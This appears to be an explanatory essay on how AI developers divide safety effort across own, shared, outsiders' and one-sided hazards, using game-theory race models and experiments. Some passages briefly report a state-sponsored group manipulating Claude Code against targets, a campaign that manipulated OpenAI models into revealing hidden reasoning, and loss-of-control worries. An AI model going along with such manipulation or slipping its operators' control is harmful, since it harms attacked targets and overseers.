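# How AI developers should divide safety effort when hazards matter differently to their rivals

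## Who bears the loss: own, shared and outsiders' hazards

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models can, for example, give a customer bad advice, help a criminal break into a network, or take actions that their operators did not want and cannot easily undo. Developers lower these risks by testing models before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests, protecting them from theft and monitoring how people use them. This work takes staff, computing power and time that could otherwise go into better products, so a developer has to decide how much effort to put into safety and which hazards to focus on.

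How an AI developer should divide its safety effort depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer it. A company with competitors has a business reason to prevent losses it would bear itself. That reason is weaker when the whole industry would share the loss, and the company may have no business reason to act when outsiders would bear it. Economists developed this theory for problems such as polluted rivers and faulty brakes well before anyone applied it to AI.

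### What safety effort costs

Safety effort is the staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delay and lost features it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes what this involves. Developers spend money on cleaner data, tests and research into a system's social effects. They may also give up performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or revenue, as when a company declines to build certain kinds of facial recognition. Delay can be a bigger loss than any of these if the first company to market can lock in customers and hire the scarce researchers. But Askell and her colleagues concede that this advantage may not exist in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear, and where they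 benefit from doing so, a developer loses little by spending a few more months on testing.

Outsiders know little about how much developers spend on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed some standard figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called these numbers conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. It also acknowledged that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

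Staff counts are even rougher. For the Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. We can't tell from any of these figures which hazards the effort went to, and a company could double its safety staff without reducing some hazards at all.

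### Four kinds of hazard

An own hazard is a possible harm whose cost falls mainly on the developer that causes it. The simplest example is a faulty product. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines travel agencies that rent a language model to answer customers. The language model gives unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking, and the agencies' reputations suffer. In Tsoy's analysis, nobody blames the developer, but it still has a reason to fix the fault because agencies will pay more for a safer product. It may spend too little, since the fee doesn't return the full value of the improvement. Harm to a developer's customers is therefore an own hazard only to the extent that those customers can make the developer bear the cost.

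Loss of control over AI systems is a shared hazard, meaning a possible harm that would fall on all competing developers, whichever of them caused it. Control is lost when a system pursues something its operators do not want and they can no longer stop or correct it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet. That would harm the other developers no matter whose model started it, because they need the internet too.

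The loss from an outsiders' hazard falls on people who are neither the developer nor its competitors. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real person without that person's consent. The victim did not buy the product, so they cannot punish its maker by switching to another.

The last kind is the one-sided hazard, which harms one competitor and leaves another unhurt or better off. Model theft is the obvious example. A model's abilities sit in its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies them has most of what the developer paid for. Training on the outputs of a rival's model is a milder example. In the summer of 2026, senior officials in Washington accused Chinese companies, including the maker of the Kimi models, of "stealing" from Claude and ChatGPT in this way, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for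 export controls*. The article adds that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from this practice rather than its developers' own ingenuity.

Real events usually combine these types of hazard, as Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows in the 93 of its 335 pages that cover risks. The company told investors that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and its results, which is an own hazard. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts on roughly 30 targets around the world, a few of which succeeded. The owners of those networks bore the direct loss, while Anthropic had the embarrassment of disclosing it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that hackers or insiders might also gain access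 to the company's models. A thief could be a competitor who wants the technology, but if the thief wants a weapon, the one-sided hazard becomes an outsiders' hazard.

Even the faulty chatbot is not purely an own hazard. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit rises when its competitors' costs go up, and those costs include accidents, so an accident at one agency raises its rivals' profits. The four labels therefore fit portions of a loss better than whole events. For any possible accident, one can ask how much of the loss would fall on the firm that caused it, how much on its competitors and how much on everyone else.

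### Externalities, public goods and free riding

Economists call the part of the loss borne by other people an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever decides to take it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake defect. Drivers who worry about brakes will pay for good ones, which gives the manufacturer a reason to supply them. Pedestrians who might be hit are not customers, so they don't give the manufacturer the same incentive.

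Facial recognition is a case closer to AI. A company might prefer to sell a system that nobody can use against political dissidents, but find that the safeguards cost more than they bring in if no court or regulator holds it responsible. Microsoft concluded this about its own industry and asked for regulation requiring every company to pay for safeguards. The problem is worse when the harmful activity is itself profitable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of releasing powerful models, which attracts both honest and malicious users. A developer may have to give up some sales to keep the malicious users out.

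An outsiders' hazard is entirely an externality. A shared hazard is only partly one, because it also harms the developer that causes it. Reducing a shared hazard can be a public good, which is something everyone can use without using it up and no one can be excluded from. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A lower chance of losing control over AI has both properties. If one company makes a runaway system less likely, its competitors are safer too, and the company can't exclude them from that benefit or charge them for it.

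A company cannot withhold the reduction in danger that a safety improvement brings, but it can keep the technique behind the improvement secret. Economists call such a technique a club good, because any number of people can use it at once but the owner decides who may, as with a journal that only subscribers can read.

This tempts developers to free ride, which means leaving others to pay for a benefit they will enjoy anyway. Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little AI safety because a developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit. A developer that might be ruined by a runaway system may still pay for some safety, since a party with enough at stake will pay for a public good even if nobody else contributes.

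The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) that drew on more than 100 experts, gives much the same diagnosis. Under market failures, they write that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. Their example is also non-consensual intimate imagery. They add that a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence that such measures work over the long term.

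Liability law could in principle make the company pay for the harm it causes, and victims can already sue under existing law. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because responsibility is scattered among those who train a model, those who build applications on it and those who use it, and the facts a court would need are often not public. If they are right, which kind of hazard a developer faces depends partly on how good the evidence is. The developer bears the loss from harm to a customer as long as the customer can show where the harm came from, but can otherwise treat it as somebody else's problem.

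All this is an account of incentives. The survey says only that companies "may" face these trade-offs, and it does not estimate how large the distortion is. A small model can at least show how the sizes relate to each other.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of safety effort, and each further unit spent on a hazard prevents a little less expected loss (the probability of the harm times its severity) than the unit before. The best division is then the one where the last unit spent on each hazard prevents the same loss. If the last unit prevents a loss of 5 on one hazard and 2 on another, moving a unit from the second to the first prevents about 3 more, and the developer should keep moving units until the difference is gone. A hazard should get no effort if even the first unit spent on it would prevent less loss than the last unit spent elsewhere.

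Companies and governments can both use this rule, but they will get different answers because a company following its own interest counts only its own loss, while a government acting for society counts everyone's.

Suppose two identical developers have 60 units of effort each. Each has an own hazard, from which it would lose 100, and an outsiders' hazard, from which outsiders would lose 1,000 and the developer nothing. Both also face a single shared hazard, from which each developer would lose 100 and outsiders 10,000. Every hazard starts at the same probability, p, and effort x reduces it to p × exp(−0.1x), so each additional ten units cut the probability by about 63%. For the shared hazard, x is the two developers' combined effort.

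Write a, b and c for what one developer spends on its own hazard, the shared hazard and its outsiders' hazard, and b′ for what its competitor spends on the shared one. The developer's expected loss is

p × [100 × exp(−0.1a) + 100 × exp(−0.1(b + b′))]

The formula does not include c, so spending on the outsiders' hazard does not reduce the developer's own loss, and it spends 0 there. The other two terms have the same loss and the same curve, so the last unit spent on each prevents the same loss when a = b + b′. The developers are identical, so b′ = b and a = 2b. With a + b = 60, each spends 40 on its own hazard and 20 on the shared one.

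Now let the two sign an agreement that serves them both. A unit spent on the shared hazard protects two companies, so it counts against a loss of 200 instead of 100:

100 × exp(−0.1a) = 200 × exp(−0.2b)

Taking logarithms gives 2b − a = 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. Since a + b = 60, b is about 22.3 and a is about 37.7. The outsiders' hazard still gets 0, since neither signatory loses anything from it.

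A planner who counts everyone's loss puts the shared hazard at 100 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,200 and the outsiders' hazard at its full 1,000:

100 × exp(−0.1a) = 10,200 × exp(−0.2b) = 1,000 × exp(−0.1c)

Taking logarithms gives b = a/2 + 23.1 and c = a + 23.0. The three efforts must sum to 60, so 2.5a + 46.15 = 60. The planner would have each developer devote about 5.5 to its own hazard, 25.9 to the shared hazard and 28.6 to the outsiders' hazard.

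The starting probability multiplies every term and so has no influence on these divisions. Setting it at 10% turns them into expected losses:

| Whose loss counts | Own | Shared | Outsiders' | Loss of each developer | Loss of outsiders | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's alone | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.37 | 218.3 | 219.0 |
| Both developers' | 37.7 | 22.3 | 0 | 0.35 | 211.5 | 212.2 |
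| Everyone's | 5.5 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 17.1 | 28.7 |

An agreement between rivals addresses only the harm they do each other. Here it shifts 2.3 units of effort per company and cuts each one's loss by about 5%. Outsiders' loss also falls by about 3%, because they are exposed to the same shared hazard. The planner's division cuts the total loss by 87% but multiplies each developer's own loss by sixteen, so self-interested developers would not choose it, either separately or together.

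The three divisions differ little on the shared hazard, even though outsiders have 10,000 at stake in it. The two developers already put 40 units of effort into it between them to protect themselves, and beyond that point extra effort reduces the risk much less. Nearly all of the planner's improvement comes from the two outsiders' hazards, whose expected loss drops from 200 to about 11.

### Which assumptions drive the numbers

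The division 40, 20, 0 holds for any curve with diminishing returns, as long as the developer's own hazard and the shared one both respond to effort along it. The other two divisions, the rivals' agreement and the planner's choice, depend on the curve's shape. In Tsoy's model, which covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety data, more slowly than under the exponential curve. With a simple curve of that family, in which the probability is p divided by one plus the effort, the rivals would agree on about 35, 25 and 0, and the planner would choose about 6, 34 and 20.

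The results depend more on the assumption that effort works equally well on every hazard. Suppose effort lowers the shared hazard at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Developers acting separately would then devote about 29 units of effort to their own hazards, 31 to the shared hazard and 0 to outsiders' hazards, while the planner would want 0, 48 and 12. Most of the effort now goes to the shared hazard, where the allocation was nearly right before. Nobody knows the true rate for something like loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, let alone say how much another year of work would help.

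A developer acting alone spends 0 on the outsiders' hazard because the example assumes that outsiders can never make it pay. If lawsuits or fines instead made each developer bear a tenth of the outsiders' loss, 100 out of 1,000, each acting alone would spend 24 on its own hazard, 12 on the shared hazard and 24 on the outsiders' hazard. With a starting probability of 10%, the total expected loss would roughly halve, to 112. But because the budget is fixed, liability for the outsiders' hazard would draw some effort away from the shared hazard, whose expected loss would rise from about 19 to about 93.

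The example fixes budgets, but in practice a developer decides how much to spend on safety as well as where. It will tend to stop when another unit costs more than it saves the company. The last unit is worth about 0.02 to a developer acting alone. Under the planner's division, it is worth about 0.57 to everyone together, some thirty times as much, so the planner would probably ask for a bigger budget too. The example also assumes that efforts on a shared hazard add up and that a competitor doesn't respond when one company does more. Both assumptions fail in important cases.

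Finally, the two developers in the example care only about their own losses. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for much of their analysis but say plainly that they do not believe it. Many people at companies care what their products do to strangers, and the paper treats pure profit-seeking as a worst case. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic "frustrating" but grants that it sometimes does admirable things that substantially hurt its own interests. His many complaints about the company make this concession more credible. In the model, a developer with such motives puts some weight on outsiders' losses. Once it counts more than about 0.2% of the harm from its outsiders' hazard as its own, it starts to move effort to that hazard.

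## Why a danger to every competitor may restrain none of them

In the budget example, each developer put a third of its effort into the shared hazard to protect itself. In practice, a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and any danger from the competitor's model will remain. So a developer can know that a disaster would ruin it and still have a business reason to hurry.

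### The race condition

Suppose two developers each choose either to stay out or to race, building the next model as fast as they can. If both race, each wins a prize V with probability w. Racing can also end in ruin, in which case every developer loses D, even one that stayed out. The probability of ruin is q2 if both race and q1 if only one does.

If its rival races, a developer that also races expects wV − q2D. By staying out it would win nothing and expect −q1D, because the rival might still cause a disaster. Racing therefore pays when

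wV > (q2 − q1)D

If a developer is sure its rival will race, it weighs the prize only against the risk of ruin that its own racing adds, called its marginal risk. It would face the rest of the danger whether or not it raced.

Suppose V is 100, w is 0.5, D is 1,000 and q2 is 10%. If q1 is 8%, a second racer adds two percentage points of risk, which lowers its expected payoff by 20, but gains an expected prize of 50. It expects 50 − 100 = −50 from racing and −80 from staying out, so it races. Its rival reasons the same way, so each expects to lose 50, although both would have had 0 if neither had raced. Each would also race if it expected the other to stay out, because a lone racer takes the whole prize and expects 100 − 80 = 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by one choice whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

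If q1 is 4%, a second racer adds six percentage points of risk. Racing against a rival still gives −50, but staying out now gives −40, so a developer whose rival is racing does better to stay out. This holds whenever q1 is below 5%. One developer will still race, since a lone racer expects 60, and each would like to be that one. The other faces a 4% chance of ruin that it did nothing to cause.

The size of the disaster matters too, even when a second racer adds little. In the table below, V, w and q2 are unchanged, and in every row both developers get 0 if neither races.

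| q1 | D | Both race | Race alone | Stay out while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,000 | −50 | 60 | −40 |
| 8% | 1,000 | −50 | 20 | −80 |
| 8% | 2,000 | −150 | −60 | −160 |
| 8% | 3,000 | −250 | −140 | −240 |

When D is 2,000 and q1 is 8%, a developer still does slightly better by racing if its rival races. But racing alone is now worse than staying out, so each would stay out if it trusted the other to do the same. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where neither does. Once D passes 2,500, a developer would rather stay out even if its rival races. A developer that expects its rival to race can ignore the size of D only if a second racer adds no risk, so that q1 equals q2.

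A developer's own hazard restrains it much more effectively than a shared one. If D is again 1,000 and q1 is 8%, but racing also exposes a developer to lawsuits with an expected cost of 31, then racing against a rival gives −81, compared with −80 for staying out, and racing alone gives −11. Both developers therefore stay out, although without the lawsuits they would both have raced and accepted an expected shared loss of 100.

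In these calculations, the winner keeps its prize even if ruin follows. This is unrealistic but changes the results little when D is at least ten times V. A more serious simplification is that each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other does.

### Helmets and fund managers

The economist Thomas Schelling opened a 1973 essay on choices of this kind with ice hockey. Players knew that a blow to the head could maim them, but most went without helmets. They thought a helmet might put them at a slight disadvantage, and most other players weren't wearing one. Some said they would gladly wear a helmet if the league required everyone to.

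Hockey players who go without helmets resemble developers in the first race, because each gives up safety for an advantage that disappears once everyone does the same. But a head injury is an own hazard. A helmet protects its wearer whatever the other players do, whereas a developer that stays out of the race still faces most of the danger. Hockey players therefore had more reason to be careful than developers do, and they still played without helmets. The rewards also differ, because two developers that both move faster may both earn more, while players gain no advantage over one another if they all take off their helmets.

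Fund managers offer another comparison. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for an investor's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled how concern for reputation can lead managers to copy each other, even when their own information favours a different choice. Employers in the model cannot observe a manager's skill directly, but they know that skilled managers tend to see the same signs and make the same choices. A manager who loses money alone therefore looks unskilled, while one who loses it alongside others can blame bad luck.

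A chief executive is in a similar position if they fear falling behind alone more than a crash that takes everyone down. The analogy works for moderate losses, such as a fall in the whole industry's share prices, after which investors can still compare companies. It breaks down for ruin, because the fund manager minds a shared loss less when someone will later compare him with others, and after a real catastrophe nobody may be left to make the comparison. The race condition also doesn't depend on this psychology. A developer can count D in full and still race, because it would suffer most of the loss even if it stayed out.

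### What the published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that most later work on AI races cites. In it, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

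Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut makes a disaster more likely only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if that figure is above 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are perfectly safe. Five teams each choose a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity brings it down to 20%. A team in a field of five expects someone else to finish first four times out of five, and in those cases its own caution would have protected nobody. This is the race condition again, with the added danger weighted by the chance that it matters.

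Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk. For two teams with the same μ and e, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when both capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

Teams in this model do care about disaster, and they would all be fully safe if they were indifferent to who won. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the model to analyse a remedy that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which firms commit in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that every firm valued as highly as its own victory, the effective enmity would halve. Bova and colleagues also point out that the original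 model assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, changes one feature and reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Every player ends up with a working product and chooses how few restrictions to put on it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past some unknown point they set off a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player more careful than its most reckless rival weakens its product without reducing the risk, so in any stable outcome (at least where players don't randomise) all of them are equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the preferences of the player who values victory most relative to survival.

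Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, recalled thinking it better to submit to the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, after colleagues had raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans. In the model, a player who felt that way would put no value on victory if it meant any added risk. But his restraint would not lower the danger as long as another player was prepared to go further.

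Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe rises steadily as players loosen restrictions. How far they loosen them then depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If a product 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time, the least dangerous stable outcome for two players has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If the same lead wins 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 42%. It is also always stable for every player to be totally reckless, since nobody gains by being the only careful one.

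With five players the two figures fall to about 4.5% and 32%, so two rivals are usually the worst number in Polborn's model. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more teams mostly meant more danger. The models differ in whose caution counts. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team finishes first, which is less likely when there are more teams. In Polborn's, a player that goes further than everyone else always adds to the danger and bears the full loss no matter how many others die with it, while its extra strength is less likely to decide the contest when there are more competitors.

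### When shared ruin drops out altogether

The boldest version of the argument comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He has two states in mind, the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader takes a share 1 − S of its value V while the follower gets S. Otherwise both lose D. Their payoffs are

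Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not contain D. The value at which deployment would be worth doing on its own merits does rise with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

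Suppose I is 10, π is 0.9, D is 1,000 and S is 0, so the winner takes everything. A player will deploy to get ahead of its rival once the system is worth about 11, even though deploying only makes sense for it at about 122. Doubling D raises the 122 to 233 but leaves the 11 unchanged. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone.

A private liability behaves differently because it enters only the leader's payoff. If the leader alone had to pay 500 for deploying an unsafe system, the threshold for deployment would rise from 11 to about 67. A liability of 2,000, or twice D, would raise it to 233, the threshold a planner counting both players' losses would choose. Tan suggests that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe,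 so the idea suits severe accidents that people survive. Sharing the prize also works, but in this example the follower would have to receive about 48% of the value to close the suicide region.

D cancels exactly only because both players have the same π. Tan also considers a player that thinks it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 90% and the rival's at 85%, then with a D of 1,000 it sees a benefit of 50 in deploying first, and it will deploy regardless of what the system is worth. D now gives it a reason to hurry. In terms of the race condition, this developer believes that q2 is lower than q1. If both rivals believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and fear of the disaster makes both of them deploy sooner.

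### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

All of this assumes that someone will race whatever a careful developer does, and the assumption is stronger in some models than in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot choose to build nothing, so some team always finishes, and only which one and how safely can vary. In Polborn's model, players choose simultaneously, so each has to take the others' recklessness as given. He notes that if they moved in turn, only the best of the stable outcomes would remain. That would rule out cases where everyone is reckless only because everyone expects it, but not cases where a small lead is so decisive that total recklessness is the only stable outcome.

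Tan openly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default and compares leading with following. He does not compare either with a world where both wait, which would be safer on his own assumptions because his π rises with time spent on safety research. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from ruin exceeds the advantage of moving first. He accepts that a player that could verify that its rival was far from deployment would again consider whether deployment was worthwhile in itself. The claim that the size of a shared disaster never deters anyone is therefore much too strong as a general rule. It holds for a player that expects its opponent to deploy at the same risk if the player holds back.

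The heads of two leading AI developers have said that their choice to pause depends on whether their rivals pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask when a rival would carry on instead of pausing.

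In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop for good, and the danger depends only on how far the leader has gone. Each firm sees at once if the other stops. They show that the race must then end no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and, left alone, would rather stop too. The table's third row shows the same effect in a simpler case. If D is 2,000 and one developer visibly drops out, its rival expects −60 from continuing and 0 from stopping. If D is 1,000, dropping out doesn't make the rival stop, because it expects 20 from continuing alone.

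The result depends on both visibility and trust. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, racing until disaster is also a stable outcome. It becomes the only stable outcome if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a type that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can keep both firms racing, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

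A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of it. When the hazard is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and when the hazard is high, a pattern of restraint is stable but racing isn't. The table's rows with a q1 of 8% follow the same order as D rises. Firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so their restraint doesn't depend on concern for anyone else. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

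Armstrong and colleagues thought that information was dangerous, but these two papers mostly find the reverse. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model chose only once, so a team that saw a rival close behind could do nothing except cut its own safety. Firms that can watch each other and respond have a reason to stop that those teams lacked. Real developers can respond, but they disagree about how large the hazard is, whereas *Racing to Ruin* assumes that both firms know its size. Like Polborn's most reckless player, a developer that thinks the danger is small will carry on where its more worried rival would stop.

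*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further objection that a party that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing may not serve even its own interest. The first example shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose D is 1,000, q1 is 8%, and the rival is certain to race if the developer does. If holding back would cut the chance of the rival racing below 62.5%, the developer should hold back, because it would then expect to lose less than the 50 it would lose in a race. If the rival would still race with a probability of 80%, the developer should race too. The case for racing can therefore depend on an estimate of the rival's behaviour, and a company that wants to race has a motive to put that estimate high.

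### What people do in race games

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited online. Each played a company racing one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

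The more often players chose Unsafe, the more they risked a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the game. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

How safely people played did not differ significantly between a maximum of 90% and one of 60%, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either.

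The payoffs may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 points when the maximum risk is 60% and about 7 when it is 90%. But a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe gets only 5.4. Against such an opponent, always choosing Unsafe was therefore better than always choosing Safe in both groups, even though the risk was private. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 points, slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so Unsafe was a reasonable choice there.

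The opponent's last move did predict behaviour. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

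For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but players with similar averages can still play differently. The researchers also sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

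It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The larger models did not take that test, so the finding may not apply to them, but it is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a measure of how cautious a model would be when advising a real developer.

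In both studies, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which is their main limitation for the question of shared hazards. It was an own hazard, like a hockey player's head injury. Earlier models in the same line of research also work this way. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that others catch developing unsafely loses its benefit because people stop using its products, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), its safe competitor then collects the whole benefit of that round. No player in the 2026 experiments could ruin an opponent, so the results cannot show whether people discount a disaster that would reach them even if they acted safely.

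The games were also short, the players were strangers who could not negotiate, and nobody had a board, a regulator or a reputation to consider. Companies might be more careful, or under more pressure. The most relevant finding for them is that players chose Unsafe after their opponent did, and tended to return to Safe when their opponent returned to it. If developers behave even somewhat like this, whether a rival goes ahead anyway depends partly on what it has just seen the others do.

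## Hazards that hurt one competitor and help another

A one-sided hazard hurts some developers and spares others, whether or not the victims took the risk, and a competitor may even gain from a victim's loss. In the race models, by contrast, a disaster ruined every developer, and in the experiments a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In mid-June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30. Meanwhile, Cohere, a Toronto developer whose models customers can run on their own computers, had a "huge number of inbounds" from worried companies and governments, its chief AI officer said in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026).

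The victim of a one-sided hazard bears the loss, so it has the same reason to prevent the hazard as it would an own hazard. Its competitors, however, have no reason to help prevent a loss they gain from, and may have a reason to cause it. Cohere didn't have to do anything to benefit from the order, but a company that copies a rival's model causes the rival's loss.

### Two ways to copy a model

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weights. A thief with enough computers can then run the model.

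Distillation copies what a model does without touching its weights. The copier sends the model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. According to a warning quoted by Computer Weekly, developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. US security agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, accept that distillation itself is legitimate. In the September 2026 advisory covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they objected to coordinated extraction through misused accounts and to efforts to get round developers' controls.

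A student model is usually an imperfect copy. Just Security points out that it is difficult to measure from outside how much a copier gains from a particular campaign. The gain probably depends on the abilities the campaign targets and the skill of the copier's engineers. Many models reason through a hard task step by step before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful to copiers because it can contain information that the answer leaves out, so some developers hide it from users.

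### What OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning. The company defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. It says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, and that nobody broke its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

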